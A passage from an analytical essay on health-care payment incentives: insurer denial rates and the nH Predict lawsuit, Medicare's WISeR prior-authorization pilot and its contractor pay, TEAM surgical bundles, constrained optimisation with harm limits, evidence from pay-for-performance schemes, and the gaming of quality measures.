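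At the 2024 rates, patients appeal about 10 of every 100 denials and win 8, so at least 8 of the 100 were wrong by the standard of whoever heard the appeal. If the 90 denials that nobody appealed were all wrong too, the total would be 98. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case or a determined relative, so the appealed denials may differ from the rest, and the true figure could be anywhere between 8 and 98. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor has supplied a missing document, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

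A class action filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90%, because patients win more than nine in ten of their appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, of every 1,000 patients refused care, two appeal and about two win. Those wins are strong evidence that the two refusals were wrong, but they don't show that 90% of the other 998 were.

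Patients in nursing homes have particular trouble appealing. They may get only two days' notice that payment will end, and a patient who stays on during the appeal has to pay the bill if she loses. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the lawsuit, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care after the insurer stopped paying, until he died the following year.

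In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the company had broken that promise or refused care that patients needed.

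### How WISeR's contractors earn money

Traditional Medicare has mostly avoided prior authorization. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, doctors submitted 1.7 requests per member to private plans in 2024, compared with about 0.02 per person in traditional Medicare. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), which extends prior authorization to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Terzo writes that about 6.4 million people in those states have traditional Medicare. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

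When CMS (2025) announced the pilot, it explained that a doctor can treat a patient without requesting approval first, but a reviewer then examines the claim before Medicare pays. A doctor who treats a patient without approval therefore risks not being paid.

Each state has its own contractor, usually a technology company, which CMS encourages to use artificial intelligence. Medicare's ordinary contractors receive the cost of their reviews. WISeR's receive a share of what Medicare does not spend. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* starts with the averted spending, the amount that Medicare would have paid for the denied services, and then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's accuracy and speed. In outline:

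payment = averted spending (after the discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier.

Terzo puts the contractors' share at up to 20%. At 20%, a contractor that denies a $1,000 injection earns $200 before the discount and the quality adjustment. If it approves the injection, it earns nothing and still pays for the review.

CMS added several safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria. According to the pilot's official FAQ, posted by Warren County, NJ, CMS may expel a contractor that is often wrong, it pays only once per patient however many requests the contractor refuses, and contractors bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions. The National Law Review reports that if a doctor resubmits a request, CMS can withhold the contractor's payment for up to a year to see whether the denial stands, and that it takes the payment back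 if the doctor wins an appeal.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained an internal guide in which low quality scores cut a contractor's pay by only 5–10%. The cut applies to all of the contractor's pay, so it is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. Even so, a contractor with a 10% cut would earn more if careless reviewing increased its averted spending by 12%, since 1.12 × 0.9 is slightly more than 1. With a 5% cut, a 6% increase would be enough. Expulsion is the stronger threat, if CMS is willing to expel the only reviewer in a state.

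The safeguards work best for patients whose doctors persist. Resubmissions cost the contractor money, and it loses its fee if an appeal succeeds. But the appeal that the National Law Review describes begins after a doctor has provided the treatment and billed for it, despite being told that Medicare would probably not pay. If the doctor and patient give up instead, there is nothing to appeal. The contractor then keeps its fee even if the patient needed the treatment, and these are the cases in which CMS is least likely to find out.

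### Delays and denials in the released records

EFF requested documents about WISeR in January 2026 and sued in March, after CMS missed its deadlines. The first release, about 1,000 pages, included contracts, weekly status reports and complaints from doctors. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes a second release, in October, of more than 800 additional pages.

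Delays are the best-documented problem. Contractors should answer requests within three days, or one day if the case is urgent, but the status reports record many late answers, including one that took 83 days. Healthcare Dive reports that University of Washington hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average and had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections. Washington's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. The association represents hospitals that dislike the pilot, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes it, published the survey. However, CMS's own letters to the contractors describe similar backlogs.

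Those letters date from the first three months. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, summarises them and the replies:

| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Joined a month late; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
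| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal not working a month after it was due | No written reply in the release |

CMS told Innovaccer that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines. EFF writes that CMS also required a corrective plan from Virtix Health. On its website, Virtix says it helps care happen quickly, accurately and within Medicare's criteria.

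Much of this looks like the result of a rushed launch rather than a plan to refuse care. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Innovaccer earns nothing from approvals, so it probably wasn't trying only to maximise its fee. But a delay can hurt a patient whatever its cause. Ohio doctors described patients crying from pain while they waited, and one doctor had cases pending for over a month and a half. These accounts come from a feedback form, which unhappy doctors are more likely to fill in.

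Patients also lost time to the approval requirement. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. Curry made one trip only to learn that he needed approval, and a second to get the injection, which Medicare still paid for. The extra trip doubled his driving from five hours to ten, and he skipped a third trip to fill in a form about how he felt.

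The denial figures are harder to use. EFF counts more than 20,000 denials by two contractors in the first three months, while Terzo, citing the same release, gives 5,944 for two contractors over the same period. Either they are counting different things or one of them is wrong. EFF also found that Virtix had denied more requests than it approved, but that alone cannot show whether Virtix was too strict or whether many of the requests failed Medicare's criteria.

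In Texas, the contractor at first approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) summarised. Clinicians approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first, so the human check matters. EFF contrasts the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is unfair to the pilot, because private plans review many kinds of care, whereas CMS picked WISeR's services for being prone to waste and fraud. A reviewer who approved 92% of requests for those services would arguably be rejecting too few.

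### Fewer injections, for an unknown reason

The first study of what happened to patients' care appeared in JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who also led the two-year study of joint-replacement bundles, used Epic Cosmos, a database of the electronic health records of more than 300 million patients. They and their colleagues compared monthly use of WISeR's services among traditional Medicare patients in the six states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it.

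According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*, patients received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and about 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The researchers also checked services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did. Use of those services did not change significantly, so the approval requirement is a much more likely cause than a general decline in the six states.

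The effect on injections shrank quickly:

| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | –21% | –9% |
| Other targeted services | –21% | –18% |

Neprash and Barnett suggest that the new system may have taken time to run smoothly, or that doctors learned what reviewers wanted. Barnett, quoted in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), said the extra work might bring "relatively little change in who gets care". If doctors are learning to write better requests for the same patients, the pilot will take up everyone's time and save little.

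Postponement would produce the same pattern. Suppose that doctors would normally give 100 injections a quarter and that the pilot permanently prevents 15 of them. If delays push another 6 from winter into spring, the first quarter has 79 injections and the second has 91, which match the falls of 21% and 9% that the researchers found. The lasting effect would then be a 15% fall, which should appear in the third-quarter figures. If doctors are adapting instead, the third-quarter fall should be 9% or less. The records of long waits make some postponement likely.

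Neprash stresses that the study cannot show whether patients needed the care they missed. The health records cover only what doctors did, so they cannot show whether a patient who stopped asking for an injection recovered, found another treatment or stayed at home in pain. The summaries also do not separate injections that a contractor refused from those that a doctor never requested. This distinction matters for judging the safeguards, because review by a clinician can protect a patient only if a doctor makes a request.

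### CMS's case and the votes in Congress

CMS argues that the pilot targets services of little value, some of which can harm patients, and that prompt review need not delay good care. It says its market research found that private plans made decisions much faster with newer technology, and that some plans reported almost instant approval where the criteria were clear. CMS may later exempt doctors with good records from review. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the agency was committed to timely and accurate decisions and would act against contractors that fell short. CMS sent the first warning letters within six weeks of the launch, which partly supports that statement.

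WISeR may save less than one would expect from the controversy. KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, because few patients use the listed services and most of the spending on them goes to skin substitutes. That spending had grown mainly because prices rose, and prior authorization doesn't affect prices. CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide at the same time, so a drop in spending on them would not by itself show that WISeR had worked.

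The law under which CMS runs the pilot allows it to test ways of spending less while preserving or improving the quality of care. Evidence that patients got fewer injections addresses only spending. CMS has commissioned an evaluation, and the contracts for it are among the documents that EFF lists. To assess quality, the evaluators would need to know how patients in the six states were coping with pain and daily activities, and compare them with patients elsewhere.

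Members of Congress have tried to stop the pilot without waiting for this evidence. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that CMS's notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. This allowed lawmakers to seek its repeal through a resolution, but in July the Senate voted 50–46, along party lines, against taking it up. Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare.

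That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could end WISeR before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. If the pilot survives, CMS may add more companies, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waiting several weeks for any of those could do far more harm than a late injection for back pain.

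## Objectives that include patient outcomes

If a cost target does harm because it leaves out patients' health, the obvious remedy is to include it. A payer can assign a monetary value to health, forbid savings that push harm above a limit, or pay more to hospitals whose patients do well. It can also let hospitals keep less of what they save, so that they gain less by cutting useful care. These designs differ mainly in how much the payer has to know about patients.

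### Putting a price on health

Health economists count gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts for less, depending on how people rate that state. A payer that decides what a QALY is worth, V, can judge any change in care by

net benefit = V × QALYs – cost.

Suppose a hospital can save $1,000 by sending a woman home a few days early after a hip replacement, but she then recovers more slowly and spends three months at a quality weight of 0.6 instead of 0.7. She loses 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 QALYs. If V, the dollar value of a QALY, is above $40,000, her loss is worth more than the $1,000 saved and the hospital should keep her. At $100,000, for example, the loss is worth $2,500. If V is only $30,000, the loss is worth $750 and she should go home.

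Maximising net benefit can limit cuts to care even if nobody has specified which care is useful. But people disagree about V, the monetary value placed on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and about the QALY itself. Someone with a disability may be assigned a lower quality weight, in which case the formula gives less credit for prolonging that person's life. Since 2010, US law has barred Medicare from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives, so Medicare has to protect quality in other ways.

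A price on harm also works only if somebody measures the harm. Suppose the payer charges the invented hospital, which could cut $11,000 from a joint replacement and whose first $3,000 of cuts is waste, but the payer's surveys detect only 60% of the harm. The sixth $1,000 cut causes $1,500 of harm, but the hospital is charged only $900, so it makes the cut. The seventh causes $2,000 of harm and would bring a charge of $1,200, so the hospital stops. It has cut $6,000 and caused $3,000 of harm, for a net value of $3,000. The best possible net value was $3,500, so even a measure that misses 40% of the harm can prevent most of the damage.

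That is optimistic because it assumes that the surveys miss the same share of every kind of harm. If they detect all of the pain but none of the work that falls on relatives, the hospital will look for savings that shift work to relatives. It would rather make a cut that costs a family $3,000 in lost wages than one that causes pain valued at $1,200.

### A limit on harm

A payer that doesn't want to price health can set a floor under it, and ask for the lowest cost that keeps outcomes above the floor. For a computer program, this is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, with situations, actions and a reward. The constrained version adds a second running total, such as harm, and a limit H:

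maximise expected saving, subject to expected harm ≤ H.

Programmers often solve this by turning the limit into a price, λ, known as a multiplier. The program maximises

saving – λ × (harm – H),

and λ goes up whenever harm is above the limit and down whenever it is below, though never under zero.

In the invented hospital, suppose H is $5,000. If λ starts at 0.2, the program cuts all $11,000, since even the $4,000 of harm from the last $1,000 cut counts as only $800. Harm then far exceeds the limit, so λ rises. At 0.6 the program cuts $6,000 and causes $3,000 of harm, so λ falls. It settles between 0.4 and 0.5, where the program cuts $7,000 and causes exactly $5,000 of harm.

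Net value is then $2,000, which is lower than with the surveys that missed 40% of the harm. This is because the multiplier is only 0.4 to 0.5, so the program counts a dollar of harm as less than 50 cents. Presumably nobody intended this when they chose the limit. A limit of $1,500 would have given the best result, but the payer could find that figure only by weighing harm against money.

Harm below the limit carries no penalty, so the program will allow harm up to the limit if that saves money. A limit on average harm also doesn't restrict how the harm is distributed among patients. An average of $5,000 could mean that every patient loses $5,000, or that one in ten loses $50,000 and the rest lose nothing.

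Another difficulty is that nobody knows the true amount of harm a new policy will cause. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, therefore write the limit as a probability:

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 – δ.

Here g measures the unwanted behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it, and δ is the chance of failure that the user will accept. They tested this on simulated people with type 1 diabetes, using a program that chose how much insulin to inject before each meal. They defined g as the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the patient's initial treatment.

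A standard learning program often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for it. Thomas and colleagues point out that such an increase could triple the patient's five-year risk of death. Their own program changed the initial treatment only when statistical tests showed that the data supported the change. It did not make low blood sugar more common in any of 200 trials, and it could find safe improvements with three to six months of data.

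The penalty failed because someone has to choose its size in advance, and a penalty that looks severe can still be too small. A constraint avoids that choice but requires enough data to rule out harm. To be 95% sure that early discharge seriously harms fewer than 1% of patients, a hospital would need to see about 300 early discharges without serious harm. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not prevent kinds of harm that the user didn't think of.

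### Letting the hospital keep less

Shared savings protect patients without measuring their health at all. The payer lets the hospital keep only a share, s, of what it saves. If the people making decisions give harm a weight of α, as in Ellis and McGuire's model, they go on cutting as long as

α × extra harm < s × extra saving.

Suppose that α, the weight that staff give to harm, is 0.3. If the hospital keeps everything it saves, it makes the ninth $1,000 cut, because staff count the $3,000 of harm as $900. It cuts $9,000 in total, for a net value of –$1,500. If it keeps half, each $1,000 cut earns it only $500. Staff count the harm from the sixth cut as $450 and from the seventh as $600, so the hospital stops at $6,000, for a net value of $3,000. Halving the share of savings that the hospital keeps has the same effect on the total cut as doubling α.

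| What the optimiser pursues | Cut | Total harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings alone | $11,000 | $18,000 | –$7,000 |
| Savings minus 60% of harm | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Savings, with harm of at most $5,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| All savings, with 30% weight on harm | $9,000 | $10,500 | –$1,500 |
| Half of savings, with 30% weight on harm | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Reducing the share of savings works only if the manager or program already gives some weight to patients. One with an α of zero will cut the full $11,000 however small its share. A smaller share also weakens the incentive to remove waste. If finding a cheaper implant costs $600 in staff time for every $1,000 saved, a hospital that keeps half the savings won't look for one.

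### Medicare's newest bundle

Many contracts combine shared savings with a quality score, so a hospital with a better score keeps more of the savings. Medicare's Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), which began in January 2026, works this way. CMS sorted 803 areas into groups, then picked 188 areas at random, according to IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary. Nearly all acute hospitals in those 188 areas must take part. TEAM covers five kinds of surgery: joint replacements in the leg, repairs of broken hips and thighs, spinal fusions, heart bypasses and major bowel operations.

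An episode starts with the operation and ends 30 days after the patient leaves hospital. CMS bases the target price on three years of spending in the region, adjusts it for how sick the patients are, and subtracts 1.5% or 2%. A hospital can earn the difference if it spends less than the target, and may have to pay if it spends more. However, every hospital could opt out of penalties in 2026, and hospitals with many poor patients can do so until the end of 2028.

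CMS's *Quality Scoring in the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM)* (2025) explains how the score is built. CMS ranks the hospital on each measure against hospitals across the country, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. It then averages the ranks, giving more weight to measures that apply to more of the hospital's episodes. A hospital that ranks 60th on readmissions, 50th on safety and 40th on patients' own reports might get 51.4. The payment is

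bonus = savings × [1 – 10% × (1 – score/100)].

A hospital with $10,000 of savings receives all of it if its score is perfect, $9,500 if it scores 50 and $9,000 if it scores zero. If a hospital owes money, a perfect score reduces the amount by 10%, or by 15% for some hospitals that qualify for lower risk.

TEAM's measures are better than those in CJR, the earlier joint-replacement programme. One is the share of hip and knee patients who report a substantial improvement in pain and function about a year after surgery, which an episode's cost does not measure. The table draws on CMS's *Quality Measures in the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM)* and on HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), written for hospital finance staff.

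| Measure | Counts towards payment | Data behind the first score |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions, whole hospital | From 2026 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Safety problems, combined | 2026 only | July 2023 to June 2025 |
| Pain and function after hip or knee replacement | From 2026 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Deaths among surgical patients with complications | From 2027 | July 2024 to June 2026 |
| Falls with injury | From 2027 | 2027 |
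| Breathing failure after surgery | From 2027 | 2027 |
| Outpatients' understanding of recovery instructions | From 2028 | – |

The 2026 score uses only data from before TEAM began, so cutting care too far in 2026 cannot lower a hospital's score for that year. CJR had the same flaw when it started. If a hospital lacks the data for a measure, CMS gives it a score of 50 for that measure.

### Would the score stop a profitable cut?

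A bad score reduces a hospital's bonus by at most a tenth. If further cuts raise its savings by more than a ninth, the hospital earns more even if its score drops from 100 to zero. Suppose the invented hospital's score falls steadily from 100 to zero as its cuts go from $3,000 to $11,000. The hospital would earn $4,875 if it stopped at $5,000, but $9,900 if it cut all $11,000. WISeR's contractors have much the same incentive, because their quality scores also adjust their pay by a few per cent.

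The score would probably not fall that far in practice, because some of the measures are too broad to show the harm. The readmission measure covers the whole hospital. If a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and 500 of them are in TEAM, 40 extra readmissions among those 500 would be a serious failure but would raise the hospital's rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

The cap on bonuses is likely to protect patients more than the score does. If the invented hospital used to spend $25,000 on an episode, its target price is $24,500 after the 2% discount. In the track without penalties, the cap is 10% of the target, and the hospital reaches it after cutting about $2,950, when it is still removing waste. In the track with the largest gains and losses, the cap is 20%, so the bonus keeps growing until cuts reach about $5,400. That is just past the point where net value peaks in the example,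 though a real hospital might have much less waste to remove.

Older Medicare programmes also put some pressure on hospitals to prevent complications. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) describes one that cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst records on infections, falls and other harm acquired in hospital. A hospital with $100 million in payments would lose $1 million. If the same hospital saved $1,000 on each of 500 TEAM episodes, the most it could lose through its TEAM score would be $50,000. So managers have good reason to prevent recorded complications, but little of it comes from TEAM's formula. Their incentive to reduce pain and improve function depends much more on the TEAM score.

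Little money may depend on quality scores. Zhou and Ryan (2026), in *Simulating the Impact of the Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, used 2021 data from an earlier voluntary programme to project payments for 710 hospitals. They assumed hospitals would cut spending by $500 per episode, and estimated that Medicare would save $2.6 million in 2026 and $46.6 million in 2030. In 2030, hospitals serving many poor patients would receive an average of $962 per episode, rural hospitals $620 and other urban hospitals $77. Even at $962, the difference in payment between a perfect quality score and the worst one is about $100 per episode. The simulation covers only money, so it cannot show how a $500 cut would affect patients.

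HFMA reports that CMS wants to compare patient outcomes under TEAM's 30-day counting window with those under the 90-day window in CJR-X, the expanded version of CJR that most other hospitals must join in 2028. Under the shorter window, hospitals pay for fewer of the complications they cause. Areas were chosen for TEAM by lottery, so the comparison should be fairly reliable for joint replacements. However, TEAM hospitals will have had two more years of practice. With no large group left under the old rules, it will also be hard to tell whether both windows do harm.

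### Sicker patients and higher target prices

None of these formulas stops a hospital from choosing healthier patients. Suppose that a fit patient costs $20,000 and a frail one $30,000, and the target price is $25,000 for both. The hospital gains $5,000 on the first and loses $5,000 on the second. Risk adjustment sets a separate target for each:

target price = average price × (expected cost of patients like this one / average expected cost).

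If recorded diagnoses explain only half of the difference in cost between the two patients, the targets are $22,500 and $27,500. The hospital still gains $2,500 on the fit patient and loses $2,500 on the frail one. Better records would shrink this gain and loss, but a surgeon who has met a patient may always know things that the payer doesn't, such as how slowly the patient walks.

Risk adjustment also gives hospitals a financial incentive to record more diagnoses. TEAM partly counters this through normalisation, in which CMS scales the risk-adjusted target prices so that their average is no higher than before the adjustment. Hospitals therefore don't gain if they all record more illness. But CMS limits how far it will rescale prices after the year ends, and a hospital that adds diagnoses faster than its neighbours can still raise its own target at their expense.

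### Looking for harm outside the formula

A payer can also monitor harm without tying payment to it. To do this, it can track a balancing measure, which helps show whether an improvement in one area has caused damage in another. The share of patients discharged in an unstable condition would have been a good balancing measure after 1983, because it rose while death rates fell.

Hospitals could avoid Medicare's readmission penalty by keeping returning patients under observation. Medicare now has a balancing measure, "excess days in acute care", which counts the days that patients spend in hospital after discharge, including those in observation and emergency departments. CMS uses it for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and will add diabetes. The measure belongs to a programme that cuts payments to hospitals for failing to report, but not for reporting bad results. Hospitals therefore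 have little reason to manipulate their results, or to improve them unless somebody acts on the figures.

Patients' own reports can fill some of the largest gaps in cost data, including pain and the ability to climb stairs. But they can miss the patients who fare worst, as the CJR surveys did. A hospital paid for improvement could also encourage patients to describe themselves as worse before surgery, or prefer patients with more room to improve. And a report collected a year after surgery arrives long after the hospital has received its bonus.

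Random case audits are harder to prepare for. The payer picks a few patients by lottery, and an independent doctor or nurse reads their records, phones them or visits them at home. The auditor can ask about anything, including who has been helping the patient to wash. A hospital that expects audits loses by a harmful cut if

chance of an audit × chance that the auditor detects the harm × fine > money saved.

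If the payer audits 5% of cases and auditors detect 80% of the harm in them, a harmful cut that saves $1,000 stops being profitable once the fine exceeds $25,000. But reviewers can disagree about whether a bad outcome was anybody's fault. If they wrongly blamed the hospital in 2% of the audited cases where its care was good, it would pay an average of $25 per patient in undeserved fines. That average is modest for a hospital with thousands of patients, but a single wrong $25,000 fine could badly hurt a small one.

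Payers can also use audits to correct a formula. In the first example, if audits showed that the surveys caught 60% of the harm, the payer could divide the charge by 0.6, and the hospital would then stop cutting costs at the right point.

### Results from Massachusetts, Medicare and England

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Alternative Quality Contract, which the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts introduced in 2009. The contract gives a group of doctors a yearly budget for all of their patients' care. The doctors share in savings and losses against the budget, and early contracts added bonuses of up to 10% of the budget for good results on 64 quality measures.

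*Health Care Spending, Utilization, and Quality 8 Years into Global Payment* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2019) compared these patients with people in other north-eastern states. Over eight years, the first groups to join spent an average of $461 less per patient per year than expected from the comparison, a saving of 11.7%. The early savings came mostly from using cheaper providers, and the later ones from fewer tests, scans and emergency visits. The insurer's bonuses exceeded the savings at first, but not in later years. Most of the quality measures improved more than they did in New England or the country as a whole.

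These groups chose to sign the contract, and the quality comparison did not adjust for differences between patients. Still, the contract tied much more money to quality than TEAM does. A group with a $50 million budget could earn up to $5 million, or 10% of its budget, for its quality scores. A hospital that saves 4% on $12.5 million of TEAM episodes has at most $50,000 at stake for quality, or 0.4% of the spending.

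Medicare's hospital programmes have a weaker record. Waters, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs*, studied three of them together: the readmission penalty, the penalty for harm acquired in hospital, and a scheme that withholds 2% of payments and returns the money according to quality. Using records from 14 states between 2007 and 2016, they compared the trend in each outcome before CMS announced that it would affect payment with the trend after it began to do so.

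Of 13 measures of safety problems, five improved faster afterwards, five did worse and three showed no clear change. The overall safety score, which directly affected payment, was one of the five that did worse. More worryingly, pneumonia deaths had been falling by 5.5 per 1,000 patients in the year before the announcement, but rose by 1.4 per 1,000 in the year after the programmes began. Deaths from heart attacks and heart failure followed the same pattern.

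This is poor evidence that the programmes caused deaths. Stroke deaths, which did not count towards payment, had been falling by 6.0 per 1,000, but the decline then almost stopped. Patients with other insurance showed similar changes. A general cause, such as hospitals admitting only sicker patients, would explain all of this at least as well. But if paying for quality had greatly improved it, the outcomes that counted towards payment should have shown some improvement, and Waters and colleagues found little. They suggest that many of the measures are too noisy for hospitals to act on, and that the one programme that rewards survival pays only modest bonuses.

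England provides a more direct test of what happens to care that earns no bonus. In 2004 the National Health Service began paying family doctors large bonuses for meeting quality targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, followed 23 activities covered by the bonuses and 19 that were not, at 148 practices.

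In the first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 activities that earned bonuses. It then levelled off, but after three years 14 of them were still above the level predicted from earlier trends. The activities without bonuses stayed close to their earlier trends in the first year, but by the third year they were significantly below the predicted level.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of unpaid tasks when they compete with paid ones for a doctor's time. However, the losses were small, and care without bonuses was still better than before the scheme. Part of the shortfall may be an artefact, since an activity that already reaches most patients cannot keep improving at its old pace. The shortfall appeared after the first year, so a one-year evaluation would have shown only the gains.

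### A diagnostic program that counts the cost of tests

Designers of medical AI have begun to score quality and cost together. Microsoft's MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program starts with a short description of the patient and must request every other finding from a second model, which holds the case file.

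The researchers scored both the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the total cost of doctor's visits and tests. If they had used only one score, a program could have done well by ordering every test to improve accuracy or by guessing immediately to save money. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for generalist physicians, and spent 20% less than the physicians. It also spent 70% less than o3 did without the panel. With settings that prioritised accuracy, it diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly.

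The researchers did not let the physicians look anything up, so the comparison probably exaggerates the program's advantage. Even so, the results suggest that a program can save money on tests and still diagnose well, at least in simulated cases. But the cost figure covers only visits and tests. It leaves out treatment, harm from tests, such as bleeding after a biopsy, and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. It also does not include delay, so a test adds the same amount whether the patient gets an answer that day or three weeks later.

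The accuracy score counts all wrong diagnoses equally. Suppose a $500 biopsy finds a treatable cancer in 2% of patients, and each patient with the cancer would lose one QALY if doctors missed it. At $100,000 per QALY, the biopsy is worth $2,000 per patient tested. A program that skipped it would save $500 per patient and lose only two percentage points of accuracy, which might look reasonable to anyone who didn't know that the missed cases were cancers.

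### When the added measures become targets

The main objection to including patient outcomes in objectives is that quality measures are proxies too, and that hospitals will exploit them as they exploit cost targets. *Care that Matters* (Saver, Martin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a bonus for every patient whose blood pressure is below 140. Doctors earn it by lowering a healthy patient's blood pressure from 141 to 139, but not by lowering a heart-attack survivor's from 180 to 155, which would do far more good. The paper also cites research on England's bonuses, which concluded that doctors had begun to follow the list of targets in consultations while patients' own concerns went unheard.

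Emergency departments have a similar problem when they track the share of patients who leave before being examined, which is a reasonable sign of overcrowding. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes departments that respond by posting a clinician in the waiting room for brief examinations. The patients then count as seen, but most go back to their seats. Since those who leave tend to be younger and less ill, this may take the clinician's time away from sicker people. Chhabra accepts that such changes sometimes help patients as well as improve the figures.

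Tying payment to an outcome patients care about can still cause harm. Medicare used to include patients' ratings of their pain in hospital payments, but stopped because of growing concern that the ratings encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*). Leaving pain out of a cost target can lead hospitals to neglect it, but a payer that rewards pain relief also needs to monitor addiction.

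Each new measure also takes staff time. Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*, list "measurement overload" among the harms they found in Italy, where one national system has 88 indicators and another about 200. They also found that the figures helped regions and hospitals compare themselves and learn from each other. TEAM limits the burden by reusing data that hospitals already report, which is why it relies on a readmission rate for the whole hospital.

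The objection is weaker against measures of how patients fare than against measures of what doctors do, such as ordering a test, which doctors can do whether or not it helps the patient. A hospital can manipulate a questionnaire that asks patients how well they climb stairs, but the most reliable way to improve the answers is to help patients climb stairs better. Saver and colleagues want measures used for payment to reflect outcomes that patients value, and to come with an estimate of the benefit, the harm and the work involved.

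Payers can also make measures harder to exploit by changing them. If a payer has ten measures but bases bonuses on the same two every year, a hospital can neglect the other eight. If the payer instead draws the two by lottery after the year has ended, the hospital has to take all ten seriously, although its bonus then depends partly on luck. Chhabra recommends rotating incentives in this way. Unannounced measures go further, since the hospital doesn't know what is on the list. Saver and colleagues suggest that a formula could be kept secret, with trusted people managing it and updating it often, but they see an equally good case for publishing it so that doctors can check that it is fair. Audits offer some of the same protection as secrecy, because the payer can publish the rules without revealing which patients' care it will check.

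Finally, payers can retire measures that fail. Chhabra argues that any measure tied to payment should be provisional from the start, with fixed review dates, because people who have spent years developing a measure are reluctant to give it up. In July 2026, CMS decided to remove two measures of whether hospitals give patients treatment to prevent blood clots, and to add one of how many patients develop a clot after surgery. Hospitals will report the new measure for payments from the 2030 financial year, so the change from counting treatments to counting outcomes will take about three years from the decision.
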